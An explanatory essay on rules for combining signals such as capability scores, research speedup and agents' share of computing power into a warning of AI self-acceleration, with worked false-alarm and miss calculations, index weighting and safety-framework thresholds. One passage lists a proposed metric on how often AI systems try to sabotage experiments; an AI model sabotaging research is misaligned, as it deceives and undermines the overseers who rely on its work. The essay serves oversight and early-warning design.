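# Rules for combining several signals into a warning of AI self-acceleration

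## The signals of AI self-acceleration and what a trigger must decide

AI self-acceleration means AI systems speeding up the research that produces better AI systems. Researchers at an AI company come up with ideas, write code, run experiments and interpret the results, and AI models now do a growing part of this work. If the models help enough, new models arrive sooner, and those models help more. Governments, AI companies and outside evaluators want warning before this goes far, because laws, safety testing and job markets may not speed up with the research.

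A trigger is one way to get a warning of AI self-acceleration. It is a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding from measurements whether to act. Each measurement is a signal, such as a score on a coding test, and a signal "fires" when it passes its own threshold. The trigger fires when the decision is to act. No single signal shows self-acceleration reliably, so a trigger has to combine several, and how it combines them determines which mistakes it makes.

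### The event to detect

Several different developments go by similar names. A company might hand most research tasks to AI and go no faster, because one job that only people can do holds up the rest. AI might speed up its research at first, but the gains might fade as improvements get harder to find. Or each gain might help to produce a bigger one. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, warns against treating these as the same. Better models supply more research labor, which adds to total research effort, which yields better models, but this loop can weaken at any step, for instance if experiments run short of computing power. AI could soon take over all of AI research without progress then accelerating all the way to superintelligence.

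Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, puts the self-feeding case into mathematics. The model treats a company's AI systems, researchers and computers as one system and follows its research capability, defined by how far the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks has fallen. Three quantities settle what happens to a small improvement:

- *a*, the recursive gain: how much the improvement would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way.
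- χ, the operational closure: the fraction of that gain, between 0 and 1, that survives review, testing and integration into the next model.
- σ, the frontier hardness: how quickly further progress gets more difficult as capability rises.

Burtsev combines them into a reproduction number, *R* = χ*a*/σ, much like the one for an epidemic. A small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if *R* is above 1, because gains then reproduce faster than research gets harder, and dies away if *R* is below 1.

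The awkward part, for anyone designing a trigger, is that crossing 1 need not look like anything. Near the threshold, a small extra gain grows at a rate of roughly

*v*σ(*R* − 1) / (1 + *v*σ*R*τ)

where *v* is the current pace of progress and τ is the delay before an improvement comes back as faster research. Take some made-up values: *v*σ of 1 per year, a delay of six months, and *R* at 1.1. The extra gain then grows by 6% or 7% a year and needs nearly eleven years to double. The system has become self-amplifying and no chart of test scores would show it. With *R* at 2, the model's full equation gives a doubling time of about sixteen months, which somebody would notice.

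Progress can also speed up without any change in *R*, because more chips or more staff raise *v*. So rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification.

Looking at each company separately can also mislead, because improvements spread between companies. Suppose two companies each have an internal reproduction number of 0.7, and each passes improvements to the other with a strength of 0.4. Neither is self-amplifying alone, but together they are, because their combined reproduction number is 1.1.

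This is a minimal model, and Burtsev offers its scenarios as demonstrations rather than forecasts. The threshold does have independent support, since Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues derived a closely related condition from economics. Measuring *R* would require estimating gain and hardness over several generations of models, and Burtsev judges that existing tests capture parts of the loop without showing how better AI changes the productivity of later research. Every available signal is therefore a proxy, so a workable trigger has to use a looser criterion, that AI now speeds up AI research by more than some stated factor, whether or not the gains have begun to compound.

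### What companies could measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest catalog of candidate signals, with fourteen proposed metrics. Some concern human oversight of AI research, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments. Those most directly related to acceleration cover capability, research speedup, and the share of computing power or money that goes to AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own). A rise in any of these three could also have a harmless cause other than self-acceleration.

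| Signal | Metric | What else can move it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Scores on AI research tasks | Leaked test questions; changes in how the test is run |
| Speedup | Time savings that staff report | Novelty; rising expectations of the tools |
| Speedup | Trials comparing people, AI, and both together | Skill of the people recruited; choice of tasks |
| Speedup | Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | Larger training runs; better data |
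| Agent share | Split of computing power between activities | Efficiency breakthroughs; customer demand |
| Agent share | Computing costs as a percentage of research spending | Bigger training runs; chip prices; waste |

Chan and colleagues consider the metrics most useful in combination, since one can make up for another's weaknesses. For example, they would be more worried if AI's role in high-stakes decisions and defects in AI-written work both rose than if only one did. But they give no rule for combining the metrics, and don't say how many must move, how far, or what to do when two conflict.

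They also concede that many of their metrics lag, recording automation that has already happened. The relation between automation and progress may also be very uneven. AI could do nearly every research task while a single human job holds back the whole process, and automating that last job could speed progress up dramatically while barely changing the metrics. The last job might be setting the overall direction of research, a possibility for which Chan and colleagues cite *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report by Helen Toner and colleagues for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center at Georgetown University. The report describes where experts at a workshop on automating AI research agreed and disagreed.

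### Coding and research capability

Capability is the leading signal of the three. A model has to be able to do research work before it can speed any up.

The best-known measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. It measures task difficulty, not how long the agent can run. The agent's chance of success can still vary widely among tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of around that length it always succeeded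 at a third, always failed at a third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

If a trigger used a horizon of, say, 24 hours as its threshold, it might be hard to tell whether a model had passed it. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task set at the time, because the set held too few long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the 24-hour threshold.

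Two statistical re-analyses suggest that the growth of the horizon is a more reliable signal than its level, with one exception. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were off by as much as people differ from one another. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, so growth is not a safer signal than level across the 2-to-30-minute range.

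*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest capability update for public models, was published on November 20, 2026. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure." According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities kept growing exponentially. The models' judgment lagged behind, however. They designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

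OpenAI's own figures are similarly uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs finished models. A trigger based only on the training-run figure would fire long before one based only on the inference figure, though both could accurately be labeled "research capability."

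Another problem with calling this a leading signal is that outsiders may see it late. METR needs at least a week or two to run an evaluation and doesn't cover every model. The time horizons it regularly publishes are for public models, while companies use unreleased ones internally.

### Research speedup

Speedup comes closest to the event itself, and it is the hardest of the three to pin down.

Companies can cheaply survey researchers on how many hours AI saves them or how much faster a given task goes, and Chan and colleagues rate this as highly feasible. The answers are subjective, and they leave out any task that researchers no longer consider theirs. Controlled trials give stronger evidence by comparing people working alone, AI working alone and the two together on matched tasks. But they need expensive experts, and human performance varies enough that results are hard to compare from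 one year to the next.

The remaining method is to measure the pace of progress in finished models. If reaching a given score takes half the computing power it took a year ago, efficiency has doubled. Unlike surveys, this method measures real output, but the results arrive late because somebody has to train and test the new model first. They also reveal little about the cause of the progress. The choice of metric matters too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found acceleration on three metrics, mostly measures of programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields automatically, which makes them natural targets for training, so the speedup may not extend to work that is harder to grade.

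METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has moved opinion more than any other measurement. It put progress at Anthropic at about twice its historical rate. From that figure, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone accounts for a speedup of 1.7 times.

Lifland and colleagues stress that a 1.7-fold speedup in overall progress is much bigger than a 1.7-fold rise in staff productivity, because labor is only one input to research and computing power is another. If, for illustration, progress grows with the square root of labor when computing power stays fixed, then 1.7 times the progress takes 2.9 times the labor. A trigger set at "a twofold speedup", without specifying the quantity, could fire years earlier under one reasonable reading than under another.

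Here too, outsiders see only part of the evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump. That argument fails once the chart includes Anthropic's internal models.

### The share going to AI agents

If agents do real research work, a company will probably give them a larger share of its computing power. Chan and colleagues suggest measuring how a company splits its computing power among training, experiments, agents that staff use internally, and service to customers. The informative measure is the ratio of internal use to customer use, because internal use alone can rise when a company grows without changing how it does research. A simpler accounting measure divides computing costs by total research spending.

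This signal probably appears between the other two. Managers are unlikely to move chips to agents until the agents can do something useful, so the spending trails capability, but it shifts before better models come out. It is also the signal most easily inflated by waste, because researchers can use agents heavily without getting good work from them.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published on September 6, announced that the company had an "automated research intern," a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments. A post on a Korean developers' forum, PyTorchKR's *OpenAI, 자동화 연구 인턴 목표 달성 발표와 함께 공개한 사내 측정치* (2026), gives the release's main figure, which put agent labor at 3.1 times human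 labor. A follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), came out on November 18 and again compares agent use with the cost of human labor. Udinmwen reports that some researchers' agents now cost as much as $23,000 a day.

These figures are ratios to human labor and individual bills, and they don't convert into the share of the company's computing power that a trigger of this kind would need. Chan and colleagues class that share as highly sensitive because it exposes a company's resources to its competitors. OpenAI also cautions that the overall pace of progress probably won't keep up with its activity metrics, because research has many possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore shouldn't take 3.1 times the labor to mean 3.1 times the progress.

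### When the readings disagree

On November 5, 2026, METR published its estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled. In a capability update fifteen days later, it reported on models designing new evaluations, a job that AI researchers do themselves. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

More evidence for the skeptical side came in November, when *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported tests of six models on Epoch AI's own work tasks. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of its index of benchmark scores.

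Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, challenges estimates of the time horizon by comparing them with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, a reconstruction of the best horizon on September 1 gives 26.7 hours. Naam puts that at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal figures of about twelve and nine minutes. Those are the largest ratios in the piece. Comparing the same models on both sides is fairer, and it reduces the ratios to 33 and 41, which are still large.

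Differences in what was measured explain part of the conflict. METR's standard tasks are self-contained and a computer can grade most of them, whereas work inside a company is messy. The required success rate also matters a great deal. OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of tasks lasting two to four hours, but their horizon falls to minutes if they must succeed 80% of the time. Naam's data also leave out Anthropic, the one company behind METR's estimate of doubled progress.

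The failure at designing evaluations is harder to dismiss, but that task requires original ideas, and AI could speed up research considerably by writing code and running experiments for people who supply the ideas. That seems the most likely explanation for the evidence so far. If so, a trigger that requires AI to produce original ideas would not fire during a large speedup.

### Errors, rules and responses

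A trigger can fail in two ways. A false alarm is when it fires but the event isn't happening, and a missed warning is when the event is happening but the trigger fires too late to help or not at all.

There are four common ways to combine signals into one decision:

- An any-of rule fires when at least one signal fires.
- An all-of rule fires only when every signal does.
- A *k*-of-*n* rule fires when at least *k* of the *n* signals do, for example two out of three.
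- A weighted index combines the readings into one number and fires when that number passes a set level, so a high reading on one signal can make up for a low one on another.

The late 2026 readings above show that people can agree on every reading and still reach different decisions if they use different rules. Suppose a trigger used three signals: designing an AI evaluation that METR's staff find useful, a doubling of the pace of progress, and agent labor above twice human labor. If we accept METR's estimate, the last two have fired and evaluation design hasn't. The any-of and two-of-three rules would then fire, the all-of rule wouldn't, and the index might, depending on its weights. Which rule errs less depends on how often each signal is wrong and whether the signals tend to be wrong together.

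The right rule also depends on what happens when the trigger fires. Let *p* be the probability that the event is happening, given the readings. Let *F* be the harm done by responding needlessly and *M* the harm that the response would prevent if the event were real. Responding is worthwhile when *pM* is larger than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means *p* is above *F*/(*F* + *M*). A government's request for information might do 1 unit of harm if needless and prevent 99 units if the event were real, which justifies sending it at any probability above 1%. A needless halt to training does far more harm. If it does as much harm as a justified halt prevents, the probability has to pass 50%. A government could reasonably apply an any-of rule to the same three signals for the request and a much stricter rule for the halt.

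The less demanding response can also improve the readings. Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data for its assessment, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A regulator with the power to see that material, even in confidence, could request it and then judge much better whether the more demanding response was justified.

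## Four ways to combine three signals, worked with numbers

To compare the rules by their errors, you need to know how often each signal is wrong. Nobody knows that for AI self-acceleration, because there is no set of past episodes to count. The example in this section, including its numbers, is therefore invented.

In this simplified example, a government agency reviews three signals every quarter: AI capability, research speedup, and the share of computing power going to AI agents. Each signal has a 10% chance of firing when AI is not accelerating its own research, and an 80% chance when it is. In either situation, the signals are independent, so whether one fires doesn't affect the chance that the others do. Real signals would be less accurate and less independent, and some would be more accurate than others.

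### Errors in one review and in twenty

An any-of trigger stays off only if all three signals do. Without acceleration, the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, so the trigger gives a false alarm in the other 27.1% of reviews. It misses a real acceleration only when all three signals miss it, and the chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

Under the all-of rule, a false alarm requires all three signals to fire falsely, but one silent signal is enough for a missed warning. Under the two-of-three rule, a false alarm happens when exactly two signals fire falsely, which can happen in three ways, or when all three do. In the table, *f* is a signal's chance of firing falsely (0.1) and *d* is its chance of detecting a real acceleration (0.8).

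| Rule | False alarm, per review | Missed warning, per review | At least one false alarm in 20 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-of | 1 − (1 − *f*)³ = 27.1% | (1 − *d*)³ = 0.8% | 99.8% |
| Two-of-three | 3*f*²(1 − *f*) + *f*³ = 2.8% | 3*d*(1 − *d*)² + (1 − *d*)³ = 10.4% | 43% |
| All-of | *f*³ = 0.1% | 1 − *d*³ = 48.8% | 2% |

The two-of-three rule gives fewer false alarms and fewer misses than any one of its signals, which each have 10% false alarms and 20% misses. Counting votes from only two signals can't improve both rates. Requiring both signals gives 1% false alarms but 36% misses, and accepting either gives 4% misses but 19% false alarms. Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987), in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*, found that a system of three or more sensors can outperform its most reliable member, even when the sensors report only yes or no.

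The last column covers five years of quarterly reviews in which no self-acceleration is happening. An any-of trigger would almost certainly give at least one false alarm in that time, and more than five on average. I expect officials would stop listening well before the fifth. Even the two-of-three rule, at 2.8% per review, has a 43% chance of giving at least one false alarm.

Repeated reviews reduce the risk of missing an acceleration entirely. The all-of rule misses a real acceleration in nearly half of reviews, but the chance that it misses it four times in a row is under 6%, so most of its misses only delay the warning. Whether a delay of two or three quarters is tolerable depends on how fast the acceleration is.

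Both calculations assume that errors are independent from quarter to quarter, which is doubtful. If leaked test questions inflate a capability score this quarter, they will still inflate it next quarter. If all errors persisted, twenty reviews would have the same risk of a false alarm as one, and a trigger that missed the acceleration at first would keep missing it.

### How costs choose the rule

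Whether a 27% false alarm rate is acceptable depends on the response. As before, responding is worthwhile when *pM* exceeds (1 − *p*)*F*, where *p* is the probability of acceleration, *F* is the loss from a false alarm and *M* is the loss from a miss.

To get *p*, the agency needs a starting probability and a likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing these readings if acceleration is happening, divided by the chance of seeing them if it isn't. The agency multiplies the starting odds by the likelihood ratio to get the new odds. Suppose the agency starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19.

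| Signals firing | Chance with acceleration | Chance without | Likelihood ratio | New probability | Respond if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 72.9% | 0.011 | 0.06% | 1,700 false alarms |
| 1 | 9.6% | 24.3% | 0.395 | 2% | 48 false alarms |
| 2 | 38.4% | 2.7% | 14.2 | 43% | 1.3 false alarms |
| 3 | 51.2% | 0.1% | 512 | 96% | 0.04 false alarms |

In the row for one signal, the probability of acceleration falls from 5% to 2%, because the two silent signals are stronger evidence than the one that fired. An any-of rule still makes the agency act in this case. That can be sensible, but only because responding is a small burden compared with the harm of a miss. The agency would be wrong to defend the rule by citing the strength of the evidence.

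The agency can use the last column to choose a rule. Any-of is best if a miss is between about 48 and 1,700 times as bad as a false alarm, two-of-three if it is between about 1.3 and 48 times as bad, and all-of if it is between about 0.04 and 1.3 times as bad. Below about 0.04, the agency shouldn't respond even to all three signals, and above about 1,700 it should respond without waiting for any.

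The earlier request for information, where a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, falls under the any-of rule, and the halt to training, where the two are equally bad, falls under the all-of rule. For a response in between, perhaps compulsory extra testing, a miss might be 10 times as bad. If a false alarm counts as one unit and a miss as 10, the expected loss per review is about 0.26 for any-of, 0.25 for all-of and 0.08 for two-of-three. Any-of does badly because it raises too many false alarms, and all-of does about as badly because it misses too many real cases.

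The starting probability matters as much as how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If it is 20% instead of 5%, any-of becomes the best rule once a miss is about 10 times as bad as a false alarm, and two-of-three is best from there down to about 0.3 times as bad. The halt would then need two signals instead of three. I suspect much of the disagreement about how strict a trigger should be comes from disagreement about how likely acceleration was before anyone looked at the signals.

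### Why the best rule is a weighted sum

So far the agency has considered only rules that count how many signals fire. Each of the three signals can fire or not, which gives eight patterns. A rule can respond or not respond to each pattern, so there are 256 possible rules, and a counting rule might be a poor choice among them.

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved this kind of problem in 1933. They set a limit on false alarms and then looked for the rule that detects the most within it. Responding to a pattern adds both detections and false alarms, so the agency should start with the pattern that adds the most detection per false alarm, which is the one with the highest likelihood ratio.

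In the example, responding when all three signals fire adds 0.1 percentage points to the false-alarm rate and 51.2 points to the detection rate. Each of the three patterns with two firing signals adds 0.9 points of false alarms and 12.8 of detection, and each pattern with one firing signal adds 8.1 and 3.2. An agency that can tolerate a 3% false-alarm rate would respond when at least two signals fire. This two-of-three rule detects 89.6% of real accelerations with a 2.8% false-alarm rate, and none of the other 255 rules detects more within the limit.

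The agency could instead minimize expected loss, as in the previous table. *Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) notes that the best test under either approach compares a likelihood ratio with a cutoff. The two approaches differ only in how they set the cutoff.

Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, worked out what this means for a central office that receives yes-or-no reports from several detectors. If the detectors are independent, the likelihood ratio of the whole pattern is the product of the separate ratios. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Each signal *i* then contributes

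- ln(*dᵢ* / *fᵢ*) if it fires
- ln((1 − *dᵢ*) / (1 − *fᵢ*)) if it stays silent

and the trigger fires when the total is above ln((1 − *p*₀)*F* / (*p*₀*M*)), where *p*₀ is the starting probability.

In the example, each firing signal adds 2.08 to the total and each silent one subtracts 1.50. With a 5% starting probability, and a missed warning counted as 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the trigger fires if the total is above 0.64. Two firing signals and one silent one total about 2.65, so the trigger fires. It doesn't fire with one firing signal and two silent ones, which total −0.93.

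Since every signal here adds or subtracts the same amounts, the total depends only on how many fire. A cutoff on the total is therefore equivalent to a cutoff on the count, so the best rule for equal, independent signals is a *k*-of-*n* rule. Any-of is the case where *k* is 1, and all-of is the case where *k* is *n*. Although choosing *k* well requires knowing how well each signal performs, counting the signals that fire does not, an advantage that *Distributed Detection of a Non-cooperative Target via Generalized Locally-optimum Approaches* (2016) points out.

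Counting goes wrong when some signals are more reliable than others. Suppose the capability and agent-share signals each detect only 50% of real accelerations and fire falsely 20% of the time, while the speedup signal stays as it was. If only speedup fires, the likelihood ratio is 3.1. If the other two fire and speedup doesn't, it is 1.4. The first case is stronger evidence of acceleration, yet a two-of-three rule triggers a warning only in the second. The weighted sum ranks the two cases correctly because the gap between firing and not firing is 3.58 for speedup and 2.78 for the other two combined (1.39 each).

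The signals don't have to be of the same kind, either. *Active Authentication on Mobile Devices via Stylometry, Application Usage, Web Browsing* (2015) uses Chair and Varshney's formula to judge from writing style, app use, browsing and location whether a phone is in its owner's hands. Capability scores and computing budgets differ from each other no more than these signals do.

*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) explains that the formula needs each sensor's error rates, the starting probabilities and the costs. A phone maker can measure error rates on thousands of users, but nobody can do that for self-acceleration.

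*Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks*, a recent survey by Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026), distinguishes weights from a probability model, weights from labeled data, and weights that somebody picked because they seemed reasonable. It calls the last kind heuristic and recommends validating it under the conditions where it will be used. Any weighted index of AI acceleration built today would be heuristic, and there is nothing to validate it on. Equal votes are also chosen for simplicity, but readers can see that more easily.

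Abdelkader and colleagues also point out that a counting rule needs a new threshold when some reports don't arrive. This matters for AI because the missing report may come from a company that would prefer the trigger not to fire. If the agency loses the agent-share signal and still requires two signals, misses rise from 10.4% to 36%. The rule should therefore specify in advance what happens when a signal is missing.

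### Correlated signals and movable thresholds

The gaps between the counting rules also depend on whether the signals are independent and on where each signal's threshold sits. Three perfectly correlated signals fire together or not at all, so the any-of, two-of-three and all-of rules all fire in the same reviews, with 10% false alarms and 20% misses, and the agency in effect has one signal. Even when the signals are independent, moving the thresholds can offset much of the effect of the choice of rule. Suppose the agency makes each signal harder to fire under the any-of rule and easier under the all-of rule, until all three rules have 2.8% false alarms. If the readings follow bell curves of equal width, each signal then fires falsely in about 0.9% of reviews under any-of and 30% under all-of. Misses are about 20% for any-of, 10% for two-of-three and 15% for all-of, a much narrower spread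 than the original 0.8% to 48.8%.

Real AI signals probably fall somewhere between independence and perfect correlation. Bigger training runs, for instance, can raise both the measured pace of progress and the share of research spending that goes to computing, even without self-acceleration. Suppose the three signals are perfectly correlated in half of reviews and independent in the other half. The two-of-three rule's false alarm rate then rises from 2.8% to 6.4%, and its miss rate rises to about 15%.

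An exact solution exists, but it needs even more data. *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) extends Chair and Varshney's rule to correlated signals, using correlation coefficients of every order. Three signals require eight extra numbers: three coefficients for the pairs and one for the trio, each estimated both with and without acceleration. In *Robust Cooperative Spectrum Sensing for Disaster Relief Networks in Correlated Environments* (2009), the right count likewise depends on the correlation, the detectors' performance and the limit on false alarms. An agency that can't estimate these numbers would do better to pick signals with different weaknesses, since a third coding benchmark, for example, adds little to the first two.

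### A weighted index and what its weights mean

Counting rules discard the size of each reading, so a capability score barely over its threshold counts the same as one far beyond it. Abdelkader and colleagues note that yes-or-no reports generally detect less than reports that keep the underlying measurement, and this is the main argument for an index.

To calculate a weighted average, the agency converts each signal to a scale from 0 (no sign of acceleration) to 100 (the strongest sign it expects to see). It gives capability a weight of 0.4 and the other two signals 0.3 each, and the trigger fires when the average is 60 or above.

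Now suppose capability reads 90, speedup 70 and agent share 10. The ordinary weighted average, or arithmetic index, is

0.4 × 90 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.3 × 10 = 60

and the trigger fires, although agents are getting hardly any of the computing power. This is compensation: the high readings have made up for the low one. A geometric index multiplies the readings, using the weights as exponents:

90^0.4 × 70^0.3 × 10^0.3 ≈ 43

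With the same readings and the same weights, the trigger stays quiet.

The standard reference on such choices is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). It compares two imaginary countries, one scoring 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and the other scoring 6 on each. Both have an arithmetic average of 6, but the first country's geometric average is 2.14 and the second's is 6.

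The handbook stresses that weights in both kinds of average are rates of exchange between signals, though people tend to choose them as measures of importance. The agency's arithmetic index weights capability at 0.4 and agent share at 0.3, so 3 points of capability are always worth 4 points of agent share. Anyone who chooses those weights has agreed to that trade, whether or not they would accept it if asked.

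In the geometric index, the trade-off between signals depends on their current readings. At readings of 90, 70 and 10, one more point of agent share raises the index by nearly seven times as much as one more point of capability. Someone who gives capability a larger weight, 0.4, because they think it matters most will therefore get an index that responds more to agent share at these readings.

Experts also disagree on what the weights should be. The handbook applies several respectable methods to an index of countries' technological achievement. One method gives patents 17% of the weight and ranks South Korea fifth, while another gives them 9% and ranks it second. In a warning system, a similar difference in weights could determine whether the trigger fires.

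Correlation also affects the index, because two indicators that measure the same thing give it their combined weight. Two overlapping coding tests weighted 0.2 each would count as one test weighted 0.4. But the handbook advises against automatically cutting weights whenever two indicators move together. In its example, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003 but could still measure different things.

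If a high score on one indicator should never make up for a low score on another, the handbook recommends replacing both averages with a non-compensatory method. The method it suggests compares countries on each indicator and counts only which one is ahead, not by how much. This suits rankings better than alarms. The simplest non-compensatory option for an alarm is the all-of rule.

### How the Human Development Index changed its average

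The Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income into one number for each country, has already switched from one average to the other. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) still publishes the index, and its *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) reports that the global figure rose by just 0.001 in 2025.

The index was the arithmetic mean of its three parts until 2010, when it became the geometric mean. UNDP's *Report of the United Nations Development Programme on statistics of human development* (2010) says the change was meant to limit how far a high achievement in one area could substitute for a low one in another. NYU DRI's *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010) defends the change on the principle that the less you have of something, the more you gain from an improvement in it.

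For most countries, the difference between the geometric and arithmetic means is modest. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) use Benin as an example, with scores of 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income. The geometric mean is 0.515, and the arithmetic mean would have been 0.525.

The notes also show that an index can allow more compensation at one step than at another. Benin's education score is an average of two measures, 0.578 for the schooling children can expect and 0.213 for the schooling adults have had. UNDP kept the arithmetic mean here to allow full substitution between the two, because many developing countries have poorly schooled adults and are working hard to get every child into school. An AI index could similarly average several coding tests into one capability score, then be much stricter about letting capability make up for a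 missing speedup.

The geometric mean produced extreme trade-offs at the bottom of the scale. In 2010 Zimbabwe had the lowest score in the world, 0.14, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo was next at 0.24. Ravallion, in *How can Zimbabwe avoid having the world's worst Human Development Index?*, calculated what it would take to close the gap by improving only one component. Zimbabwe would have needed to raise life expectancy from 47 to 154 years, or schooling to 41 years per person. With income, $240 a year per person would have been enough.

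UNDP surely didn't intend to suggest that Zimbabwe should neglect clinics and schools. Ravallion attributes the result to the new formula combined with the choice of zero. Zimbabwe's income was very close to the minimum on the scale, so its income score was almost zero, and multiplying by that score reduced the effect of the other scores. A later paper, *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), argues that the change greatly reduced the implicit weight on long life in poor countries relative to rich ones, and that most users wouldn't notice. It proposes a different index that still limits substitution, rather than a return to full compensation. UNDP's minimum income was $163 in 2010 and is $100 in the 2025 notes.

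The agency's geometric index has the same weakness. If the agent-share reading falls from 10 to 1, which can happen just because someone redrew the scale, the arithmetic index drops only from 60 to 57, but the geometric index drops from 43 to 22. With agent share at 10, even perfect scores of 100 on both other signals would bring the geometric index only to 50. The trigger can't fire until agent share reaches about 18, a condition that isn't written into the rule.

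### Hard floors and overrides

The agency can write in a condition like that as a hard floor, a minimum that one signal must reach before the trigger can fire, whatever the other readings are. Suppose it keeps the arithmetic index and adds a floor of 30 for agent share. Readings of 90, 70 and 10 still give an index of 60, but the trigger no longer fires because agent share is only 10. A decent argument for the floor is that if agents get almost no computing power, they are probably not doing much of the research, and the speedup may come from more chips or more staff.

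A floor is more visible than a geometric mean, because people can read the number 30 and argue about it. But it lets one signal block the warning, and companies are reluctant to disclose one of the signals, agent share.

Suppose we add a floor to the two-of-three trigger, so that it can fire only if agent share is among the signals that fired. False alarms fall from 2.8% to 1.9%, but misses more than double, from 10.4% to 23.2%. The agency now ignores reviews in which only capability and speedup fire, even though those have a likelihood ratio of 14.2, the same as any other pair. On these numbers, the floor discards good evidence without a good reason. It makes sense only if the required signal is more reliable than the others, or if the event wouldn't count as *self*-acceleration without it.

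Overrides solve the opposite problem. Suppose capability is 20, speedup 100 and agent share 20. The arithmetic index is 8 + 30 + 6 = 44 and the geometric index is about 32. Both are below the threshold of 60, so neither fires, even though research is going as fast as the scale can measure. With a weight of 0.3, speedup can add at most 30 points to the arithmetic index, so it can't fire the trigger on its own.

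Ignoring that reading would be a mistake, because speedup is the signal closest to the event itself. The other two scores may be too low because the capability tests cover only public models while the company uses a better one internally, or because the agent-share figure is out of date. An override at, say, 95 on speedup would fire the trigger whatever the other two scores are. Hospitals use similar overrides in their warning scores, so that one extreme vital sign can be enough to call a doctor.

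Floors and overrides can conflict. If speedup is 100 and agent share is 10, the override fires the trigger but the floor blocks it. The rule has to state which one takes precedence, preferably before such a conflict occurs.

Adding an override seems to improve the counting version. Each of the three signals gets a second, extreme threshold, which it passes falsely in only 0.1% of reviews. Any signal that passes it fires the trigger alone, and the two-of-three rule still applies otherwise. On the same bell curves as before, a real acceleration would push a given signal past the extreme threshold about 17% of the time. False alarms rise only from 2.8% to 3.0%, while misses fall from 10.4% to 8.4%. One extreme reading, with the other two signals below their ordinary thresholds, has a likelihood ratio of about 8. That is enough to justify any response for which a miss is more than 2.3 times as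 bad as a false alarm.

The weak point is the 0.1% rate, which means one false reading in a thousand reviews. A thousand quarterly reviews take 250 years, so the agency would have to set its override by judgment, at extreme values of the signal, where it has the least experience.

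## OpenAI and Google DeepMind thresholds that one sign is enough to cross

Some AI companies publish safety frameworks, in which they name capabilities that could cause severe harm and commit to precautions if a model reaches them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both include AI research among these capabilities. Both use two of the three signals from the earlier example, capability and speedup, and either one alone is enough to cross a threshold. Neither company uses the third signal, the share of computing power going to agents.

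### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. In a May 2026 companion document on new legal requirements, OpenAI (2026) said the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The framework has two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical.

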